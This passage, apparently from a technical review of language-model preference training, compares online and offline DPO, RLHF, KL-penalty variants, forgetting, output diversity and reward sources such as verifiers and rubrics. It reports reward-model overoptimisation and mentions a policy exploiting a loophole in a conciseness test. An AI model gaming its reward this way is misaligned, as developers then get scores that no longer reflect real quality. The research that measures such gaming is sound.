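In a final test, pairs that included a response from the starting model worked better than pairs from two later online policies. The better-performing pairs resemble those that online training would use in its first steps. All of these policies were small by current standards, and a model replaced the human judge.

### The same optimiser, data and starting checkpoint

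Swamy and colleagues investigated why RLHF and DPO differ in practice despite the equivalence theorem by training Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The offline policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons.

For online DPO, Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 summaries of each post and had the reward model rank them. The highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new training pair. The loss, settings and number of updates were the same as for offline DPO. They used GPT-4o to compare the results on 600 posts and repeated the training with three random seeds.

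Online DPO won by 10 to 12 points, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the human comparisons. Online DPO also further improved a model that had already been trained with offline DPO, even though the reward model had learned from the same comparisons and there were no new human labels. A second pass of offline DPO did not match this improvement.

"Online" has a weaker meaning here than in Tang and colleagues' study. Swamy and colleagues drew all the samples in one batch from the model at the start of the round. A policy can therefore gain a lot from samples that are not refreshed during training.

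They tested several explanations for the gap:

- **The KL penalty works better online.** Both versions used the same form of regularisation, so this can't be the whole explanation.
- **Extra samples make optimisation easier.** Adding prompts from the demonstration data nearly tripled the number of training pairs, but the win rate barely changed.
- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** The human comparisons covered summaries from many different policies. Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs written only by the fine-tuned model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online DPO still improved a model that had been through offline DPO.
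- **Reward models generalise better to new responses.** This was true in their tests, but they argue that it needs an explanation of its own, since both models had the same data and starting point.

Another result from the test with narrower data fits their argument less well. When the fixed responses came from the fine-tuned model itself, a first round of online DPO starting from that model only matched offline DPO. This suggests that much of the original gap came from whose responses were in the dataset, in line with Tang and colleagues' final test. However, the comparison is not entirely fair to online DPO, because offline DPO learned directly from GPT-4o's choices and GPT-4o also judged the final summaries.

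### Two cases where the gap should disappear

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one, so a reward model narrows the search for a good policy. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one was no better.

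One experiment tested whether online DPO loses its advantage when writing a summary is as easy as judging one. It used two-word summaries, for which the policy hardly has to plan ahead. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. Applying online DPO after offline DPO raised the win rate by only about 1 point.

They also tried the opposite, making judging as hard as writing, by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L. This score measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the generated summary. The reference is not part of the prompt, so a reward model would in effect have to memorise the reference for each post, and a model that had done so could write it out. Online DPO gave no improvement, but a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

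Results of 10 points in these tests would have counted heavily against the hypothesis. But someone who thinks the benefit comes from fresh samples could also explain both actual results. Twenty-five two-word summaries of the same post, drawn at the low sampling temperature of 0.1, may be nearly identical, which leaves little to learn from ranking them. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that cannot learn the score will mislabel fresh samples, so they shouldn't be expected to help. The tests therefore support the claim that online training needs an easily learned reward, but they don't show that it works by narrowing the search.

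### How well each kind of reward handles new responses

Swamy and colleagues tested three kinds of reward on held-out human comparisons. A separate reward model was the most accurate, followed by a model that scored responses by their log-probabilities, with no reference model. DPO's log-ratio was the least accurate. The order was the same when they used each reward to pick the best summary from a large enough set of samples, whether the samples came from the fine-tuned model or the DPO model.

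Razin and colleagues made the same comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward on general chat or on mathematics and tested them on three kinds of new data:

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model (%) | DPO log-ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat comparisons | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
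| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New comparisons from the same set | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

A simpler experiment shows that a log-ratio can depend heavily on wording. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained a separate reward model and a log-ratio reward to prefer agreement. Both learned to classify those eight responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward model was still always right, but the log-ratio was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

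The reason lies in how one update affects the score of a response outside the training data. Suppose only the last layer of each network changes. A separate reward model computes its score from $h(x,y)$, a vector that represents the whole prompt and response. After an update on one comparison, the score of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\eta\, g\, \big\langle h(\bar x, \bar y),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l) \big\rangle$$

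where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is a positive number and the angle brackets denote an inner product. If the network represents a paraphrase of the winner much as it represents the winner, the paraphrase's score rises too. A log-ratio changes through the probabilities of particular tokens, which compete with one another. Making "Yes" more likely as an opening word can make "Certainly" less likely. The paraphrase may therefore lose score even though its meaning is the same.

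Shi and colleagues trained a separate reward model and a log-ratio reward from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons about safety or overall quality. As the number of comparisons fell, the separate reward model did better than the log-ratio, which fits their proof that a separate model can need less data.

These results help explain why online DPO could improve a model already trained with offline DPO. The reward model must have ranked some samples better than the policy's own log-ratios did, since training on those log-ratios would have changed nothing. Swamy and colleagues think this is because judging responses is simpler than writing them. Razin and colleagues think it is because the log-ratios depend more on wording, but they accept that the difficulty of writing good responses may still explain why DPO policies perform worse.

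### Holding the judge fixed and varying only the samples

The experiments by Swamy and colleagues changed the labels along with the samples. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by scoring responses the same way in every version of the training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, separately on mathematics problems with a verifier and on real users' requests with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. In offline DPO, all the responses came from the starting model. In the other versions, the researchers copied the current weights into the response generator, either at every update or after a set number of updates.

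| | MATH500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights at every update | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

MATH500 is a set of competition problems. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test responses to general requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. Fresh samples added 5 points over offline DPO in mathematics and 23 points on AlpacaEval, although both methods used the same source of reward. An easily learned reward therefore cannot explain the difference by itself, and the mathematics experiment used no learned reward.

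The reference model may also have differed, because in some runs Lanchantin and colleagues replaced it whenever they updated the generator. Updating the reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, so the gap may not be due entirely to fresh samples. The reward model also gave long answers higher scores, and responses to general requests grew longer during training. The researchers corrected for length when choosing which version to keep, and AlpacaEval's win rate adjusts for it too.

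The samples did not have to come from the latest version of the model. In mathematics, updating the generator only every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as updating it every step. For general requests, the same interval made training unstable, but intervals of 5 and 10 steps worked. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling does no harm. Updating the generator less often also saves time, because many machines can generate responses in parallel while training continues.

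DPO with fresh samples did about as well as GRPO, so the policy gradient was not essential in these experiments. This may not hold for every reward. Shi and colleagues prove that, with the right choice of samples, the online DPO loss can approximate the KL-penalised objective, but that the error can grow with the range of the rewards. In their GPT-2 experiments with a perfect reward model, RLHF gained a clear advantage over online DPO as the reward scale increased from 0.4 to 4.

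*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that fully online methods must consult a judge throughout training, which is expensive if the judge is a person or a large model. It instead generates one batch from the model before DPO begins, a compromise close to that of Swamy and colleagues. The judge can be fairly small, though. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a model with half a billion parameters to label responses from one with 3 billion. Training on fresh samples may also make the model's responses less varied. In mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues found that the policy's choice of next token became much less random in every version except offline DPO, and adding an entropy bonus did not reliably prevent this. They caution that they measured the offline figure on the starting model's responses, so it could have missed a similar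 drop in randomness.

### Fresh samples or an easier rule to learn

Swamy and colleagues doubt that fresh samples have any value of their own, citing the data processing inequality. They add that with unlimited computation, one could find the best policy for a reward model without drawing any samples.

The experiments suggest that real training falls well short of this ideal. In Tang and colleagues' shuffling test, both policies received the same responses and labels, but one ended up better. Lanchantin and colleagues found a large gap between policies with the same judge.

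Limited capacity is one possible reason that training on a model's own samples helps. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which neither the policy nor the reward model can represent its target exactly, and online DPO beats both offline DPO and RLHF even with unlimited data. A network that cannot fit all the comparisons has to make errors somewhere, and fresh samples concentrate its accuracy on the responses it writes. The advantage can't come from extra information, because unlimited comparisons already reveal every preference. The proof assumes that the true judge labels the fresh samples, so it does not directly cover training with a learned reward model.

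The two explanations are compatible. A separate reward model often ranks new responses more accurately than the policy's own log-ratios do, especially when familiar content appears in unfamiliar wording. Fresh samples apply those rankings to responses that the policy is likely to give, rather than to ones it may no longer write. But training on new pairs improves the policy little if the rankings are inaccurate, as the ROUGE-L test may show.

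Fresh samples therefore look harder to replace than the reward model, the other part that DPO removes. A verifier can replace the reward model, and online DPO with a verifier matched GRPO in mathematics. But samples that are fresh only at the start of a round recover part of the benefit, and the loss from using no fresh samples varies widely between studies. Lanchantin and colleagues found a loss of 23 points on AlpacaEval, while Ivison and colleagues found an average difference of 0.7 points between PPO and DPO. The results differ partly because Ivison and colleagues' average includes tests of factual knowledge, which preference training barely changed with either algorithm. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, PPO led by 3.4 points.

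## Experiments that vary or remove the KL penalty

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether a KL penalty protects against a flawed reward model. They found that the penalty improved true quality no more than stopping training early would have.

The KL penalty might also keep a model from forgetting old skills, keep its responses varied, or keep training stable. A developer who doesn't need it for one of these purposes may still need it for another.

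### Overoptimisation against a simulated judge

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive because each measurement needs many new judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" judge and defined true quality as its score. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses, using 90,000 pairs for most of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

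The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how soon the proxy's errors take over. Both constants differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on $n$ and equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats if no responses tie. With $n = 1{,}000$ it is 5.9 nats, so $d = 2.43$. The gold scores below use invented constants, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$:

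| Samples per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, the first ten samples bring most of the gain, and beyond about 1,400, drawing more samples makes the chosen response worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ well.

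One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored a sponge highest. Among 100 answers, it scored one about a tornado highest, and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results from single prompts are noisy, though. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and its gold score was slightly above the sponge's.

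Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so quality fell later and more slowly. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the smaller one and so gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in PPO. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. But at any given divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without a penalty. Stopping an unpenalised run at 5 nats should therefore give about the same quality as choosing a penalty that makes the policy settle there.

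The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. The target formula implies this, since the target distribution has the highest possible proxy reward for its distance from the reference model. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the gold score will rise too, and in these experiments it did not. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two scores, Gao and colleagues left it out of all their other reinforcement learning runs.

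They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Their runs without a penalty were still somewhat restrained, because PPO limits how fast the policy changes and so slows its drift from the starting model. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. The gold judge was a network of the same type as the proxies, so its mistakes may resemble theirs more than a person's would.

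Early stopping requires an independent measure of quality, such as occasional human comparisons, because the proxy score keeps rising and can't show when to stop. Choosing the strength of the KL penalty requires the same information.

Fresh labels are another possible substitute. If a developer covers the same total distance in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels for each, the fitted curve implies that the final gold score will be $b\,d \log k$ higher than with a single stage. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that the constants are the same in every stage and that the distances can be summed across stages.

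### Offline methods overoptimise too

DPO produces a similar curve, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

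Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence from the reference model grew. With a small $\beta$, most runs peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so the models were not just exploiting a preference for long summaries.

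The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't determine its exact form.

Early stopping looks even more useful here because the best model often appears so early in training, but developers cannot tell from the usual training statistics when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between win rate and either the training loss or how accurately the log-ratios classified preference pairs. Developers would have to save several checkpoints and judge their responses.

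### Common ways of coding the penalty change its effect

Software can't calculate the exact KL divergence over all possible responses, so it estimates the divergence from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that some common ways of using the estimate do not follow the slope of the intended objective. For a sampled token, let $u$ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The two usual estimates are

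$$K_1 = -\log u, \qquad K_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

Both average to the KL divergence over the policy's samples. Many developers prefer $K_3$ because it is never negative and usually varies less.

A developer can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as in the original RLHF recipe, or add it to the loss, as in GRPO. In the reward, the estimate is a fixed score that makes the sampled tokens more or less likely. In the loss, the software differentiates the estimate itself but ignores how changing the weights would change the samples. The correct gradient generally needs both the reward term and the loss term. For $K_1$, the loss term averages to zero, so putting $K_1$ in the reward is enough.

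Suppose there are two possible tokens, A and B. The policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.5. The penalty should make A less likely. The table shows the average gradient of each version with respect to the log-odds of A, where a positive number means that training lowers A's probability:

| Version of the penalty | Gradient in this example | Training in practice |
|---|---|---|
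| $K_1$ in the reward | 0.20 (correct) | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| $K_3$ in the reward | −0.20 | Partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ in the loss | 0.40 | Stable |

The third version pushes the policy away from the reference model. Token B is rare under the policy but common under the reference model, so its $K_3$ is 2.39, compared with 0.14 for A. Because B has the larger penalty, training makes it even rarer. The second version has no effect on average and only adds noise. The fourth, which is GRPO's usual form, follows the gradient of forward KL at each token. It therefore restrains the policy but does not optimise the reverse-KL objective that most papers state.

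The last column of the table summarises tests on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which Shah and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with a verifier. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's scores with $K_1$ in the reward were on average 6% higher in mathematics than with $K_3$ in the loss, and 19% higher on college science questions outside the training task. For Llama the gains were 16% in mathematics and 4% in science. (All four figures are relative improvements, not percentage points.)

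These results complicate earlier conclusions about the penalty, because an experiment that turns off "the KL penalty" in GRPO usually removes a token-level forward-KL term. Such an experiment is weak evidence about the reverse-KL penalty in the theory. This limitation may apply to the conciseness test, in which GRPO exploited a loophole only when the penalty was weak or absent. It does not apply to Gao and colleagues' result, because they put the penalty in the reward. Shah and colleagues do not show that a correctly coded penalty is better than none when samples are fresh. With both stable versions, a smaller $\beta$ gave higher accuracy.

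### Keeping training stable

The case for a penalty is stronger when samples are out of date, as they often are in large training runs. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with three levels of delay (asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20). Training was unstable without a penalty, but adding either of the two stable versions with $\beta = 0.005$ steadied it. No version of the penalty has an unbiased gradient when samples are out of date, so unbiasedness can't explain the benefit.

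A KL penalty that stabilizes training can also limit improvement. One remedy is a reference reset, in which the developer periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. With resets, the penalty still restrains the policy's recent movement but no longer limits its total distance from the starting model. Resets can therefore keep training stable without a fixed reference, but they offer little protection against a policy that drifts towards a reward model's mistakes over many resets.

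Most tests of training without a KL penalty use verifiers, which have fewer mistakes to exploit than learned reward models. An exception is *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments using PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on general requests with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Without the penalty, the reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly as the model's divergence from its starting point rose sharply. With the penalty, training was stable, but the reward soon levelled off.

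The reward model's scores fell during this collapse, so it was not ordinary reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the reward model's mistakes to get higher scores. The KL penalty therefore seems to have prevented a breakdown in optimisation. PPO with a learned reward does not always break down without the penalty, since proxy scores kept rising in Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs.

Ma and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a refiner. They give the reference model the prompt and the policy's response, and instruct it to correct any errors while changing as little as possible. Training then makes the corrected version more likely if it earns a higher reward than the original. The reference model barely changes a response that has few or no errors, so the policy can move far from its starting point as long as its text remains sensible.

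With the refiner, the reward kept rising and training remained stable. On programming problems with a verifier, adding the refiner to DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty, raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on four coding tests by a relative 31%. The experiment on general requests is weaker evidence of better responses because the same reward model trained the policy, selected the corrections and measured the result, so overoptimisation can't be ruled out.

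### Forgetting depends more on whose samples the model learns from

Policy-gradient training often preserves skills that the training task does not use, even without a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. One group of models learned by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and the other by supervised fine-tuning on written answers. The study trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

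As GRPO improved performance on the new task, scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance only by losing older abilities, most of all in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model showed the same pattern when it learned to pick up a can.

To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller experiment. A three-layer network first learned to classify pictures of digits and clothes. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even picture. Many different policies were therefore perfectly correct. How much the network forgot about clothes depended closely on its KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digit task:

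| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, averaged over the starting model's outputs | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, averaged over the trained model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Shenfeld and colleagues provide the best evidence that forgetting depends more on KL divergence from the starting model than on the training algorithm. They calculated which perfectly correct policy was closest to the starting network, then used supervised fine-tuning to train the network on labels from that policy. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker in language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

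Another experiment tested whether reinforcement learning preserves old skills because it trains on the model's own samples or because it lowers the probability of bad responses. On the science task, it compared GRPO with a version of REINFORCE that learns only from correct samples, and with two offline methods, one of which also learns from wrong answers. Models trained on their own current samples stayed closer to the starting model and forgot less than those trained offline. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

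Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the penalty itself. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, then measured the average loss on other tasks, including two safety tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table gives the gain on the training task followed by the average loss elsewhere, in percentage points:

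| Training task | GRPO | REINFORCE | Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 18.4 / 3.4 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| MMLU | 14.6 / −0.2 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 11.1 / 38.5 |
| Countdown | 60.4 / −0.5 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 25.5 / 36.4 |

A negative loss means the other tasks improved slightly. After fine-tuning on Countdown, Llama's win rate on the conversation benchmark AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero, while after GRPO it was 42.0%.

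Chen and colleagues then ran GRPO with $\beta = 0.05$ and with no penalty. The balance between gain and loss was similar in every case except Llama trained on instruction following, so the penalty was not the main reason for the low forgetting. The tests used verifiers, and the models could already partly do the tasks. In a simulation with simple distributions, even reverse-KL training began to forget once the new task was far from anything the model already did.

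In their simulation, whether reverse KL caused more forgetting than forward KL depended on the shape of the policy. When the policy was a single bell curve that had to move from the old task to the new one, reverse KL caused more forgetting, as expected if it concentrates on one region of high reward. When the policy had two bell curves, one for each task, reverse KL moved only the second and left the first largely unchanged, while forward KL drew probability away from the old task to cover the new one. A pretrained language model probably resembles the second case more, because it already has many separate skills.

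The link between forgetting and distance was weaker in this study, with a correlation of 0.52 between forgetting and forward KL across all the models, methods and tasks. For example, training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown with GRPO moved it 71 nats without lowering its average score on other tasks, while fine-tuning it on instruction following moved it 61 nats and lowered its average score on other tasks by 26 points. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the disagreement could be noise. Even so, developers should not assume that a given number of nats is safe for every task.

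The most practical substitute for the penalty here is therefore training on recent samples from the model itself. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with little or no forgetting. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the starting model wrote was not enough.

### Keeping correct answers varied

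A policy can stay close to its starting model in KL and still lose variety. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that when answers are rewarded only for being correct, a policy gradient without a penalty converges, under certain conditions, to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. If the network can represent every distribution, this policy is the starting model with incorrect answers removed and the ratios between correct answers unchanged. In the proof, training is a series of exact projections from one set of distributions to another, but ordinary gradient steps can lead to a different policy.

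Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 50% and 10% and a wrong answer 40%. Filtering out the wrong answer would leave the correct ones at 83% and 17%. If we instead train a policy with one adjustable parameter per answer on the exact gradient of expected reward, each correct answer's parameter rises in proportion to its current probability, so the ratio between their probabilities grows. By the time the policy is 99% accurate, it gives the two answers 96% and 3%. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.55 nats, close to the minimum of 0.46 for that accuracy.

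Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, observed a similar loss of variety in small transformers that learned to find paths through a network of 100 points. The paths kept becoming less varied even after the model reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. A KL penalty preserved variety but lowered accuracy somewhat. Their policy gradient had no baseline, so every correct path the model sampled became more likely. With GRPO, the decline after perfect accuracy may not occur, because every response gets an advantage of zero when the whole group is correct.

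Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that the usual penalty points in the wrong direction. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries and compared reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between two distributions. BIRD is the training task, Spider is a different set of database questions, and the last column averages six mathematics tests with 8 to 64 attempts per problem:

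| Accuracy (%) | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, any of 16 | Spider, any of 16 | Mathematics, any of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Reverse KL recovered some variety on the training task, in line with Wang and colleagues' result. It gave no benefit on Spider with 16 attempts, and in mathematics it did worse than using no penalty. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon did at least about as well as reverse KL on the training task and kept far more of the model's other abilities.

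The direction of the divergence may not fully explain the benefit. For the forward-KL and Jensen-Shannon versions, Li and colleagues split the training prompts into two groups. On prompts that the starting model had solved at least six times out of eight, training only kept the policy close to a stored correct answer from that model. On the rest, training used a reward and no penalty. In the forward-KL version, training on the first group amounts to continued training on the starting model's own answers, so the benefit could come from that training or from splitting the prompts. If the reverse-KL version used GRPO's usual code, its gradient was already that of a token-level forward KL, calculated on the policy's own text instead of the starting model's answers.

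Extending the Jensen-Shannon term and the reward to all prompts raised BIRD accuracy with 16 attempts to 76.6%, above the starting model. But accuracy with one attempt fell to 57.4%, slightly below GRPO without a penalty. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off between variety and accuracy with a KL penalty.

Loss of variety also depends on the model. On seven mathematics tests with several attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math 7B averaged 65.4% before training and 67.7% after GRPO without a penalty, and most of the tests showed no loss. The Jensen-Shannon method still averaged higher, at 70.7%.

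Practice on stored answers can therefore replace a conventional penalty for this purpose, without keeping a reference model in memory during training. A small amount of practice may be enough. When Li and colleagues restricted it to the 692 of 8,958 prompts that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, accuracy with 16 attempts was 73.5% on BIRD and 87.2% on Spider.

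## Experiments that change or remove the source of reward

The experiments so far mostly took the source of reward as given, whether it was a reward model or a verifier. Others keep the training algorithm fixed and change where the reward comes from. The possible sources differ in how much they reveal about a response's quality and in how much work they demand from people:

| Source of reward | What someone has to supply |
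|---|---|
| Verifier | A correct answer or a test for every prompt |
| Rubric | A list of criteria for every prompt, and a model to apply them |
| AI judge with general principles | One list of principles, and a model to apply it |
| Learned reward model | Comparisons between responses to a sample of prompts |
| The model's own confidence | Nothing |
| Random numbers | Nothing |

### Verifiers, and answers they cannot check

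A verifier for mathematics usually extracts the final answer from a response and uses an algebra program such as SymPy to check whether it equals a stored answer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned from checks of this kind. But many questions have no answer that a program can compare. A proof, for example, has no short final answer. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated that at least 40% of the about 22,000 mathematics questions in their training set could not be checked by the program.

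Their method, JEPO, uses the reference answer without comparing it to anything. The model writes its reasoning $c$ for a question $x$, and the reward is the log-probability that it then gives to the reference answer $a^*$:

$$r(x,c) = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)$$

The policy gradient therefore reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer easier to predict. A second term trains the model to predict that answer after its own reasoning, as in supervised fine-tuning.

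The goal is to raise the answer's probability averaged over all the reasoning the model might write. The average of the log probabilities is only a lower bound on the log of that average. If half of the model's attempts give the answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the log of the average probability is −0.69 and the bound is −1.20. Averaging the probabilities of two samples before taking the log raises the bound to −0.95, and more samples bring it closer to −0.69.

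On competition problems with checkable answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this multi-sample version did about as well on new questions as one trained with a verifier. On the mixed set, Tang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model and scored its answers with SymPy and an AI judge. JEPO scored slightly higher than training with the verifier, mainly on questions the program could not check. Training with the verifier also improved results on those questions.

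JEPO made held-out reference proofs more probable than supervised fine-tuning did, but the researchers did not check whether the model's own proofs were correct. Likelihood can be a poor guide to correctness, since on the mixed set, training with a verifier made the model more accurate without making the reference answers any more probable.

### A rubric for every prompt

Most of what people want from an assistant has no single correct answer. A rubric splits the judgement into smaller ones that a language model can make more easily. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric for each question from a reference answer, with seven or eight criteria on average. A second model then judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

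$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion that a program can check, this is a verifier.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (applying the formula and recommending the safe dose), each with a weight of 1 in training. It also has three important criteria weighted 0.7 each, an optional one weighted 0.3, and one about a common mistake weighted 0.9. A response that meets every criterion except the safe dose still scores 0.81. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights like these can be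 brittle. They got the best results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10.

They compared sources of reward on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 of the prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. Every version except the first used GRPO:

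| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| AI judge gives an overall score | 23.9 |
| The same, and the judge sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points to the plain judge's result, and using a rubric written without one added about as much. Together they added 12 points. In a related test, rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter model without reference answers still led to a score of 31.9%, so splitting up the judgement seems to help even when the rubric adds little new knowledge.

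These scores probably overstate the benefit of rubrics, since HealthBench also grades by rubric. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the results. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over a plain AI judge was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Rubrics can also help when a verifier exists, because bad reasoning may still lead to a correct final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes one study in which combining verifiers for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

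### One list of principles for every prompt

Giving the judge a single list of principles takes less work than writing a rubric for each question. Gunjal and colleagues tested a simple version with equally weighted criteria such as "response is concise" and "response contains correct information". It did worse than question-specific rubrics because the general criteria missed what a particular question required and the mistakes models commonly made on it.

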